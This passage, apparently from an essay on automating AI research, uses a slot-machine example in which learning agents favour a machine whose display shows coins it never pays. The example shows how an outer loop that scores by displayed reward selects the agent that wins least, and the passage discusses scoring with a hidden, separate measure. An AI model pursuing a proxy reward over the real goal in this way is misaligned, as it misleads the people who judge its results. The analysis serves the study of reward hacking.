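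A faster learner can make this worse. Suppose a casino player's reward is the number of coins that a machine's display shows. Machine A displays its payouts correctly and pays on 75% of pulls. A third machine, C, always displays two coins and pays nothing. Two players start on A and stay on C once they discover it, one after 500 pulls and the other after 20. These are their average results after 1,000 pulls:

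| Player | Coins on the displays | Coins won |
|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | 1,375 | 375 |
| Fast learner | 1,975 | 15 |

An outer loop that scored players by the displays would choose the fast learner, although it wins almost nothing.

One remedy is to give the outer loop a different score from the agent's reward. The player could keep learning from the displays while the outer loop counted the coins in the tray, so rules that lead players to C would lose. AIDE² similarly judges research agents by a score they can't see. But this works only if the real goal can be measured, and the accuracy and usefulness of a language model's answers are much harder to measure than a number of coins.

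Clune's proposal would also automate reward design, since the environment generator would create the reward for each environment. People would then have to define a good score for the generator, and he leaves open how to make it produce environments relevant to human needs.
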